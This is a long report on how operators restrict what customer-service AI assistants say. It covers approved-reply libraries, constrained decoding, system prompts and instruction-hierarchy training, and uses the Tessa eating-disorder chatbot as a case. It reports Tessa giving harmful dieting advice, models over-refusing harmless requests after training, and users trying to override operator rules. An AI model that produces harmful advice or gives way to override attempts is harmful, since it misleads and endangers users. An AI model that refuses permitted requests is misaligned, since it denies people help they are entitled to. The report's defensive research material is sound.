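If the draft is "Yes, we've got this item in stock!", the customer might get the approved reply "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?" Operators can make the software more likely to retrieve an approved reply by attaching sample drafts to it.

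Replacing the model's draft with the closest approved reply corrects a bad paraphrase. If the model drafts "You can ask for a refund up to 90 days after travel", the closest approved reply is probably the airline's sentence about the issue date, so the passenger gets the right deadline. A draft that is wrong about the facts is more dangerous. If the model wrongly concludes that a promotional fare is refundable and drafts "Yes, you can get your money back", the software will look for an approved reply that says yes, and the airline certainly has one for its other fares.

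Parlant describes its approved replies as "completely eliminating the risk of even subtle unwanted or hallucinated outputs". That is true of the wording for fixed text in the strictest mode, but the model can still choose an approved sentence for a bad reason, and the customer may draw a false conclusion.

Parlant has three main modes, and only strict mode limits every main reply to the stored ones.

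| Mode | What the customer reads |
|---|---|
| Strict | A stored reply or the no-match message |
| Composited | Text that a model writes with the stored replies as a guide |
| Fluid | A stored reply if one fits well, and otherwise text that a model writes |

Parlant has described composited mode in several ways. In *Canned Responses*, the model changes its draft to mimic the style of the stored replies. In *Message Generation*, the model joins stored fragments with generated text, and mimicking style is a separate, fourth mode. In an earlier version, *Utterance Templates*, the model reworked the stored replies to suit the conversation. All of these let the model write part of what the customer reads, so an airline that uses composited mode for its refund terms still risks the model changing "may" to "will".

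### What goes into the blanks

Strict mode can also let in unapproved content, because approved replies may contain fields for the software to fill. The airline might approve "Your refund of [amount] will arrive by [date]", but the passenger cares about the amount and date, and nobody at the airline has approved those particular values.

A prewritten reply with a field to fill in is as reliable as the source of the field's value, such as a booking system. Parlant never selects a reply whose field has no value. An assistant therefore can't send "Your refund number is [number]" unless the refund system has supplied a number, which stops it from confirming a refund that never happened.

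Parlant also has generative fields, which a language model fills in from the conversation. In Parlant's own example, the template is a question about why the customer would like to return a certain item, and the model supplies the item's name. A mistake there would only be awkward. In "Your ticket is [refund status]", however, the model would supply the entire claim, and the operator would have approved only the words "Your ticket is". Even a customer's name can be a problem if customers type it themselves, since someone could register as "Winner of a Free Flight" and post a screenshot of the greeting.

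Parlant's documentation describes other ways unapproved text can reach users. A connected tool can return an entire reply for the model to choose, and an operator can replace the fixed no-match message with code that generates one. A model also writes the short acknowledgements that Parlant sends while it works, such as "Got it", unless the operator supplies its own. An airline that wants strict control has to check each of these settings as well as the mode.

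### Tessa: approved praise for harmful statements

Tessa was a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers at several universities wrote its replies, and the company X2AI, later called Cass, ran it. It led users in a fixed order through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and critical comments.

The program seems to have helped. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to either Tessa or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell more among Tessa's users at both three and six months, though the differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Tessa's users also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months. Their overall eating disorder symptoms improved more at three months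 but not at six, and the trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far the women had adopted thinness as an ideal. Because the trial compared Tessa only with a waiting list, it can't show how much of the benefit came from Tessa's particular words.

The same scripts sometimes produced terrible replies. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed conversations containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. Tessa asked one user to list things that made her feel good about herself. The user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back.

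The researchers had written Tessa's praise for users who answered as expected. They replaced most of it with neutral wording and added separate replies for negative comments. Tessa now responded to "Don't eat" by thanking the user for thinking about the question, which no longer praised the goal but did not address it either. The messages Tessa sent when it had no matching reply also caused trouble. When one user was asked to commit to "no fat talk", she asked what that was, and Tessa replied that it might have an answer in time.

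The team spent no more than 60 hours over six months reading the conversations, not counting meetings and making changes. In the last 26,305 lines of user comments, from March 2020 onward, they found only a few minor errors. The team had no fixed standard for what counted as an error, and did not test whether users were better off.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI algorithm to judge the tone of users' comments, and cites the reply about great qualities as evidence. Chan and colleagues also call Tessa a hybrid. But the algorithm only helped choose among replies that people had written, and a script with no AI would have sent the same praise to everyone. Chan's team used tone detection as part of the remedy.

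### Tessa: the 2023 failure

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, began offering the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a feature that could generate new answers. In May 2023, after news that NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She sent NEDA screenshots, and within 24 hours, on 30 May, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

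NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about the change, which it would not have approved. NEDA believed the original closed system was still running. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the feature was part of a systems upgrade and that NEDA's contract covered it. In The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), he added that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. The weight-loss advice came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider.

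Both accounts can be true. A contract may permit an upgrade that nobody at the charity knows about, particularly when, as here, the charity isn't paying for the service. Rauws's defence also shows how little the source restriction achieved. The designers had left out advice to cut 500 calories a day because of who would be reading, but that advice is common in respectable material about weight loss.

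The origin of an earlier reply is less clear. In October 2022, another charity's director sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text was scripted, not produced by generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone else added the reply to the script without the original team's approval.

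NEDA could easily have detected both changes. When an assistant may send only stored replies, software can compare every message sent with the approved list, allowing for filled-in fields, and report any message that isn't on it. This check would have caught the first generated answer the same day, and the snack advice too if NEDA had kept its own copy of the list instead of relying on the vendor's.

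### Too rigid to be useful?

Many operators find a fixed set of answers too limiting because it can't cover everything and users have to adapt to it. GovTech advised people to ask Ask Jamie one question per sentence, keep it short and leave out background information. That is difficult for a passenger whose connecting flight was cancelled while she was travelling on a promotional fare with an infant, because most of her question is background information. *Using the Help Hub answer bot*, from NSW Digital Channels in Australia, gives the practical reason for adding a generative model, which is that it is hard to write preset answers for so many topics. The Help Hub bot sends a prepared answer if one matches and otherwise generates a reply from help articles.

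That arrangement gives the model exactly the questions that nobody has written an answer for. In the worked example, the model would get all 171 questions that now receive the no-match message. Some would be harmless questions about seat colours, and others refund disputes too unusual for anyone at the airline to have anticipated.

An operator can instead use fixed answers only where a mistake would be serious. Kennesaw State University (2023) published an argument for this kind of precision, using the example of a hotel chatbot. When a guest asks about cancellation, the chatbot should use a model to identify the question and then send the policy word for word. Parlant lets an operator run an assistant in fluid mode and switch it to strict mode when the conversation turns to something like payments or legal disclaimers. If several rules apply, the assistant follows the strictest. According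 to GovTech's *Virtual Intelligent Chat Assistant (VICA)*, agencies using Singapore's current platform can also override generated answers with their preferred ones, and the platform handles more than 800,000 questions a month.

This meets most of the objection, since few people mind getting a legal notice in fixed wording. But the software now has to recognise high-stakes questions, and it can miss some. If 100 of the airline's 1,000 questions involve refund terms and the software recognises 95, five passengers get refund terms that a model wrote. An assistant that is always strict usually apologises when it fails to recognise a question, but this one gives a fluent answer, and the passenger can't tell that it isn't the approved one. An operator can make such misses rarer by switching to strict mode on weak evidence, such as any mention of money, if it accepts that some passengers will get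 stiff replies to simple questions like whether the coffee is free.

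## Forcing approved wording during generation

An operator can also let a model write the reply while software blocks every token that would depart from a set of approved replies. This method, called constrained decoding, guarantees approved wording just as a stored answer does. But the model's probabilities determine which approved reply the user gets, and blocking tokens distorts those probabilities.

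### How masking works

Suppose an airline has approved three replies for passengers who ask about a refund, beginning "You can", "You cannot" and "Please call". The software stores them as a tree, in which replies that start the same way share a branch until their wording differs. It then repeats four steps for each token:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software finds its place in the tree and lists the tokens that continue at least one approved reply.
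3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which engineers call masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and decoding selects a token.

If $x$ is the text so far, $p(t \mid x)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $V(x)$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$q(t \mid x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(t \mid x)}{\sum_{u\in V(x)}p(u \mid x)} & \text{if } t\in V(x)\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

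Where the tree allows only one token, that token gets a probability of 1, however unlikely the model had made it. The passenger always gets one of the three texts, unless the reply hits a length limit before the text is complete.

A grammar, which is a set of rules for building texts, can cover far more replies than a tree. For example, it can allow "Your refund of [amount] will arrive by [date]" with any amount and date. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how a program called a parser reads the unfinished reply and returns the tokens that the rules still allow. A model's tokens don't always match whole words, because a token can contain part of a word or run across two. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity. Handling it badly can also make the output much less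 accurate, according to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024). The method proposed there does much of the computation in advance, so it adds little or no delay and often speeds up generation.

### An approved reply that is wrong

Suppose the passenger's booking doesn't show which fare she bought, so the right reply is "Please call". The model assigns a probability of 0.06 to "You", 0.04 to "Please", and the other 0.90 to unapproved openings. After "You", it assigns 0.01 to "can", 0.03 to "cannot", and the other 0.96 to unapproved words. For simplicity, this example treats all later tokens as certain.

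Masking leaves only "You" and "Please" and rescales their probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. If decoding selects "You", masking then rescales the probabilities of "can" to 0.25 and "cannot" to 0.75.

| Approved reply | Probability without masking | With masking | Share of the three replies without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can…" | 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006 | 15% | 1.4% |
| "You cannot…" | 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018 | 45% | 4.2% |
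| "Please call…" | 0.04 | 40% | 94.3% |

The passenger gets a wrong reply 60 percent of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes this worse, because the software then picks "You" and "cannot" every time.

"You" is a fairly likely opening, but nearly everything the model would write after it is unapproved. Masking selects the first token without factoring this in, and it can't go back later. The first rescaling multiplies the probability of all three replies by 10. The second multiplies the probability of the two "You" replies by another 25, because only 0.04 of the probability after "You" was on approved words.

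In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park, Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with a real model, Mixtral. They asked it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it got right about 90 percent of the time when it could write freely. They then allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings that start with 1. About half the time the model started with 0 and had to finish 00000, and only 30 percent of its strings ended in 1.

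*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't make the correct answer less likely, as long as the rules allow that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The refund example fits this proof, since masking raises the probability of "Please call" from 4 to 40 percent. But it also raises the probability of "You cannot" from 0.18 to 45 percent. Without masking, the passenger would usually have read something unapproved, which might have been true. The paper counts an answer in the wrong format as a failure even if its content is right, so its measure can't show whether replacing unapproved answers with approved ones is a good trade.

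### Scoring whole replies

To remove the distortion, the software has to weight each token by what is likely to follow it:

$$q^*(t \mid x)\propto p(t \mid x)\;c(x,t)$$

Here $c(x,t)$ is the probability that the model would end up with an approved reply if it wrote freely after $t$. It is 0.04 after "You" and 1 after "Please". The weights are therefore 0.0024 and 0.04, which gives "Please" 94 percent of the probability. Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from this corrected distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal, which is that any two permitted outputs should keep the probability ratio they had in the unrestricted model.

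An airline with 300 approved replies can have the model score each one in full and compare the scores. A grammar may allow too many replies to score each one. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that the exact calculation is intractable in general, even if the only rule is that the text must have a certain length. Most practical methods therefore estimate $c$.

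Park and colleagues' method generates outputs repeatedly and tracks how much probability led to forbidden text. In 2,000 attempts at one programming problem, it produced a correct solution 1,588 times, compared with 12 for plain masking. On another problem, it produced 69 correct solutions, compared with 363 for masking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the method can take thousands of samples to start converging, which is too slow for a passenger waiting for one reply.

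Newer methods do the slow part in advance. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small program to predict $c$ from 1,000 free outputs per grammar. On 14 small formal grammars, one version averaged 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for Park and colleagues' method. That version came closer than masking to the undistorted probabilities on 12 of the 14 grammars. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was closest on one. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the mask switched on, using rewards for finished outputs.

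Even a perfect correction only restores the model's probabilities for exact strings, which can be a poor guide to the right reply. Each extra token lowers a reply's total probability, which puts long replies at a disadvantage. Whole-reply scoring also ignores the probability of unapproved paraphrases. Suppose the 0.96 after "You" was all on "aren't able to", which means the same as "cannot". The model then gave replies meaning "no" a total probability of about 0.059, more than the 0.04 for "Please call", yet whole-reply scoring still picks "Please call" 94 percent of the time.

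In a simpler design, the operator lists the approved replies in the system prompt, labels them A, B and C, and allows the model to write only one letter. Ordinary code then sends the matching text. Because the model chooses only one token, masking can't lead it into a branch it would have avoided, and the length of each reply no longer matters. The model can still choose the wrong letter, especially if it isn't allowed to work out the answer first.

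*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) addresses that last weakness by having the model first write a draft without the constraint, then write the constrained answer with the draft in its input. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of a very small model's answers that were both correct and in the required format from 15.24 to 39.0 percent. The user waits for two rounds of generation instead of one.

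### Structured outputs

Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step. Operators that run their own model have them, but in 2023 *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* ruled out rented services such as OpenAI's because they did not supply the full set. Developers now offer masking on their own servers. The operator sends a schema, a description of the fields the output must contain, usually in a text format called JSON. For a refund question, the fields might be "eligible" (true or false), "deadline in days" (a number) and "message" (text).

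Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that every required field is present and has the right type, but not that its value is correct. For example, "eligible: true" is valid output even when a promotional fare is ineligible. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a particular risk in small models. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) likewise found that constraints removed format errors but not content errors.

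A schema is also limited in the rules it can express. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists limits on numbers and text length as unsupported, so the airline would need its own code to reject a deadline of 900 days. The "message" field can contain any text, so an airline that wants approved wording should leave it out and build the sentence in code from the other two fields.

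Some of the loss in quality comes from asking for a format rather than from enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for masking. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

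Enforcement could still greatly reduce accuracy. For one of the three models, GPT-5.4 nano, enforcing the XML format cut accuracy on mathematics by 59.4 points, while only asking for XML cut it by 2.7. Enforcing JSON did no harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast allowed enforcement only for JSON. An operator should therefore test the exact format it plans to use, because output can be valid even when its content has got worse.

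### Quoting by pointer

If only part of a reply needs exact wording, the model can refer to a passage instead of retyping it. The software numbers the passages, the model writes something like "passage 14", and code copies that passage into the reply. The developer Matt Yeung called this pattern Deterministic Quoting. As the programmer Simon Willison notes, it is quite tricky to build, and Anthropic's citations feature now handles the hard parts.

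Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits documents into sentences or uses chunks that the operator has defined. The model produces its citations in a standard internal format, and software converts each one into the quoted text and its location. Because software extracts the quote, Anthropic guarantees that every pointer leads to a real place in the supplied documents. The operator doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output, though the input gets slightly longer.

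Pointing to a rule prevents the altered quotes that some models produced in the clinical test described earlier. But the model can still point to the rule for the wrong fare, or quote "We may refund the booking fee" and leave out the next sentence, which excludes promotional fares. Operators can make such omissions less likely by putting each rule and its exceptions in one chunk. Pointing also doesn't constrain the sentences the model writes around the quote.

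### Disclaimers added by code

Code can attach the approved text of a required statement, such as "This is general information, not financial advice", after the model has finished, so the model doesn't need to write it. This takes almost no time, works with any model and guarantees the exact wording.

The operator must still decide when to attach the statement. If the code adds it to every reply, it never misses one, but people who see the same warning under an answer about opening hours will probably stop reading it. If the code adds it only to replies about investments, the system has to recognise those replies, and it will miss a few. The code should also add the statement to the conversation history so that the model can refer to it when a user asks what the last line means.

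A disclaimer can't repair the text above it. Tessa's weight-loss advice carried one and was still dangerous for people with eating disorders.

### Lists of forbidden words

Masking can also block certain words and allow all others. An airline might forbid "guaranteed" so that its assistant never describes a refund that way. The software does this by setting the token's probability to zero.

Blocking a word by its tokens can fail because the same word can be split in several ways. A model might write "guaranteed" as one token, as "guarantee" and "d", or as "guar" and "anteed". If the software blocks only the first, rescaling makes the other two more likely, and the passenger sees the same word. Checking the letters instead of the tokens solves this, but the operator then has to choose between matching whole words and matching parts of words. Matching whole words misses other forms, such as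 "guarantees" when the list contains only "guaranteed". Matching parts of words catches more, but a ban on "fat" would also block "father".

Blocking a phrase at its last word can change a claim. Suppose the airline forbids "full refund", and the model has already written "You will receive a full". The model gives "refund" a probability of 97% and "credit" 2%. Blocking "refund" raises "credit" to 67%, so the assistant will probably offer a full credit, which the airline may not offer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces this error to the same cause as the "You cannot" error, which is that the software commits to an opening even when its most likely continuations are forbidden. Software that can backtrack and try another opening avoids some of these errors but takes longer.

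The most serious weakness of banning words is that the assistant can use synonyms. "You're certain to get your money back" makes the same promise without a forbidden word. Nguyen and colleagues had four small models label film reviews as positive or negative, then allowed them to answer only with ten other words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 percentage points, but the models still labeled 76 to 86 percent of reviews correctly. The researchers consider this promising for content filtering, and it is if the operator objects only to a word, but it also shows how easily a model can make the same claim in other words. The ban on "guaranteed" also blocks "A refund is not guaranteed", which the airline would probably like its assistant to write.

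### Adaptive content restriction

Operators that rent a model often can't mask tokens, so they have to ask it to avoid certain words. In *Adaptive Content Restriction for Large Language Models via Suffix Optimization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They used GPT-4 to choose 80 harmless terms, such as names of companies, countries and fast foods, and to write questions likely to elicit them. They kept 400 questions, five for each term, and tested five small models with three, six or nine terms banned at a time.

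The simplest approach put "Please exclude words:" and the list of forbidden terms before or after the question. The proposed method starts with that instruction placed after the question, then repeatedly swaps the instruction's tokens for others that make the forbidden terms less likely while keeping the answer relevant and fluent. The first number in the table is the share of replies with none of the forbidden terms, and the second is a quality score from 0 to 1 given by a judging model.

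| Model | No instruction | List before question | List after question | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.16 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 / 0.69 | 0.23 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.70 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 / 0.78 | 0.18 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.61 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

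The optimised text worked best on every model, but on Llama 3.1 more than half of the replies still contained a forbidden term. Vicuna reached 80 percent, but its quality score of 0.12 suggests that many of its replies were close to useless. The questions were chosen to elicit the terms, so ordinary customers would trigger far fewer failures. The models are also small and old, and current ones probably follow such an instruction better.

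Finding the optimised text took 7 to 30 minutes on a powerful chip and required access to the model's internals. The operator can then use the text on a service that doesn't provide that access. In a very small test on Poe, a website that hosts many models, text optimised elsewhere raised Mistral's success rate only from 0 to 17 percent.

Li and colleagues also tried masking the first token of each forbidden term. They say this ensures that no term appears, which is true only if the software blocks every token that could begin one. Masking also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. With six forbidden terms, Llama 3.1's quality score was 0.31 with masking, compared with 0.54 for the optimised text.

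The study counts a reply as a success if it replaces "Apple" with "a major player in the technology sector". That suits a publication that wants to keep a company anonymous, but an airline that forbids "guaranteed" would count a reply as a failure if it made the same promise in other words.

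## Instructing the model what it may say

An operator can also describe in ordinary language what the assistant may say and rely on the model to comply. This takes little work, works with any rented model, and can cover wording, claims, sources, topics and position on a single page. But an instruction only makes some replies more likely than others, whereas a stored answer or a mask can make a reply impossible.

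### How a system prompt works

An airline's system prompt might read: "You are our help assistant. Answer only questions about bookings, baggage and refunds. The refund deadline is 90 days from the ticket's issue date. Do not promise exceptions." Special markers separate this text from the passenger's question, but the model reads both as one sequence of tokens. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the passenger's message and $r$ the reply so far, the probability of the next token $t$ is

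$$p(t \mid s, u, r)$$

The airline's sentences affect this probability in the same way as the passenger's do. No separate component reads the system prompt and enforces it, even when the prompt tells the model to answer only from certain documents.

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to favour $s$ over $u$. Suppose the passenger writes, "Please confirm that I can still apply next year." The input then contains both a rule against promising exceptions and a polite request for one. Developers train the model to choose between them.

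### Training models to rank instructions

The idea comes from OpenAI. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models often gave an operator's instructions no more weight than text from users and strangers. They proposed a ranking, with the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and web pages and other tool results last. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it:

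1. A model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer that the whole request deserved. This taught it to obey users whose wishes fit the operator's.
2. For conflicts, a model wrote system prompts with rules such as "never give legal advice", and then user messages designed to get each rule broken.
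3. The target answer was whatever the model would have written if it had never seen the conflicting message. Sometimes the researchers instead generated answers repeatedly until another model confirmed that one kept the rule. If no useful answer was possible, the target was a refusal.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and on ordinary tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning from human ratings.

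The model trained with the ranking examples did better on every main test of robustness than a model given the same training without them, by up to 63 percent. On kinds of conflict left out of training, it did better by up to 34 percent. Merely describing the ranking in the system prompt worked much less well. Training on the ranking examples also led to some extra refusals of harmless requests, mainly on two tests built to look like attacks.

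Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the ranking into a formula. OpenAI now places its own instructions above the operator's, and it calls the operator a "developer", which can confuse anyone who reads its documents alongside other companies'. Let $B_0$ be all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank $i$, counting down from the top. Then

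$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the airline requires the model to give the correct deadline and the passenger asks for a reply in French, the model can do both and should give the deadline in French. If she asks it to confirm that the deadline is next year, the model should ignore her request, because no reply could satisfy both her and the airline.

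The formula protects only the instructions the operator wrote down. If the system prompt doesn't include an instruction to mention the exception for promotional fares, the model can leave it out when a passenger asks for a one-line answer and still follow the ranking.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. Each task had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as including a certain word, and a short program that checked compliance. A second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them based on which ones worked, so the conflicts got harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure.

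Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and the score on conflicts between operators and users rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Users may notice slightly worse chat responses, because the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of how much people would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models trained on a ranking of instructions can still give the user's request too much weight, so researchers still need better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates examples by running code for two competing text-processing instructions, which produces a good and a bad answer without a human or a judging model.

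### When users ask for what the operator forbids

The broadest recent measurement is *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer. It tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 499 scenarios in which a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. On average, the configurations followed the operator's rule 84.6 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage for several kinds of rule.

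| What the operator's rule covers | Average of 32 | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics and stance | 93.8 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 72.6 |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5 | 97.9 | 91.7 | 62.0 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 55.5 |
| Disclosure of information | 82.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 41.3 |
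| All rules, including limits on tool settings | 84.6 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 60.4 |

Topic limits therefore work well, and the choice of model matters more than the kind of rule. Among rules about content, models did worst on those that required them to retain certain details from a record, which the average configuration obeyed only 68.7 percent of the time. This matters to an airline because the exception for promotional fares is a detail that a passenger would like the assistant to leave out.

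These percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary traffic, where most passengers never ask for anything forbidden. On requests that didn't challenge the rules, the models passed 96.6 percent of the tests. Some users deliberately try to talk an assistant out of its instructions, and an operator should expect them to succeed more often than ordinary customers.

Wording the rule more firmly helped a lot. On 99 scenarios that appeared in several versions, a plain rule held 78.3 percent of the time, and adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override it raised this to 93.2 percent. A third version also prescribed a refusal, and the score fell to 85.0 percent, with DeepSeek V3.1 falling from 88.6 to 41.1 percent. Replies in the third version counted as failures if they lacked the prescribed refusal, so the models may not have broken the original rule any more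 often. An operator who cares about the exact wording of a refusal should still have code send it.

### More rules, more misses

System prompts grow. Someone complains about a reply, the operator adds a rule, and after a year the airline has 80 of them.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with a benchmark called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words. Software counted how many of them appeared. When given 500 words, the best model included 68 percent. The two strongest models were nearly perfect up to at least 150 words and then declined, others declined steadily from the start, and the weakest dropped sharply after a few dozen. When given around 150 to 200 words, models missed noticeably more of those late in the list than early ones, so operators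 with long prompts had reason to put the important rules first. When models missed a word, they usually left it out rather than using a variant.

Those figures are out of date. In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that newer models included all 500 words. It had to build a 10,000-word vocabulary to find their limits. GPT 5.5 included 99 percent of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half at 2,000.

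A rule to include a word is easy to follow, though, because the model can quickly check whether it has complied, and every such rule applies to every report. An airline's rules are more like "mention the 14-day condition if the airline cancelled the flight, but not if the passenger did". *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each, and found that compliance generally fell as the instructions got longer. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30 percent of them, according to the literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

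The same review describes a 2026 test by Eliav with 10 to 160 rules that software could check. By 80 rules, almost no answer from any of five models was without a violation, however the list was formatted. This is compatible with the Arize result because the two tests counted different things. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time, and misses are independent, only $0.95^{80}$, or 1.7 percent, of its answers follow all of them. At 99 percent per rule, 45 percent do. GPT 5.5's 99 percent at 5,000 words still meant about 50 missing words per report.

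An operator who uses another model to check whether its assistant obeys the system prompt may also overestimate how often it does. Kutomanov cites work by Harada and colleagues in which 65.7 percent of answers met all ten instructions according to a judging model, but 21.3 percent did according to a program.

### Long conversations

When a passenger opens with a 100-token question, a 500-token system prompt makes up five-sixths of the input. After 20 exchanges of 300 tokens each, it makes up about 8 percent. The rest of the conversation can then make the model less likely to follow the prompt's rules, just as it can make the model less likely to keep to approved wording.

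SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov summarises, tested whether models kept to rules on matters such as style, language and length over 50 turns. Compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11 percent between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38 percent with several rules at once, and by more than 40 percent with rules introduced one after another. Replacing a rule partway through brought compliance back to its starting level, but it then fell faster.

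That recovery suggests that models follow recent instructions better, and other results in the review support this. In a 2024 test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points. Mittal found in 2026 that when the model also had a demanding task, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 percent. The operator's software can add such a reminder to every turn using only a few extra tokens.

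In Mittal's results, the extra task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions, but it reduced compliance with requirements for the end of the answer by up to 50 percent. This suggests that when a question is complicated, a model is more likely to follow a rule against legal advice than a rule to finish with a disclaimer. The operator can use code to add the disclaimer instead of relying on the model.

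### Following a whole policy

Most of these tests check one reply against simple rules, but a customer-service assistant has to apply a policy manual over a whole conversation and take actions, such as cancelling a booking. Sierra, a customer-service AI company, created the τ-bench family of tests, which measure this with a simulated customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the assistant to refuse and others require it to take the correct action under the policy.

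The easier versions are close to solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.3 percent on telephone support (LLM Stats, *Tau2 Telecom*) and 91.9 percent on shop tasks (LLM Stats, *Tau2 Retail*). Airline tasks are harder. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, which the model marketplace runs continuously, GPT-5.1 ranked first on 20 November 2026 with 80.0 percent. In OpenRouter's October run, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.2 percent, Gemini 4 Argon 78.7, Claude Opus 5.5 75.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.0.

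No model in either run scored much above 80 percent, probably in part because of the test itself. A task passes only if the final booking records match the reference exactly and the assistant's messages contain certain strings. An assistant that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the required string is "23553". The simulated customer also sometimes ends the conversation too early. But an assistant that does nothing passes the tasks that call for a refusal.

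Many failures also don't breach policy. On Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the three best agents scored 0.97 to 0.99 for compliance but completed only about 79 to 83 percent of the tasks. The weakest scored 0.78 for compliance. An airline that wants to know how often its assistant breaks the rules should count breaches separately from failures to help.

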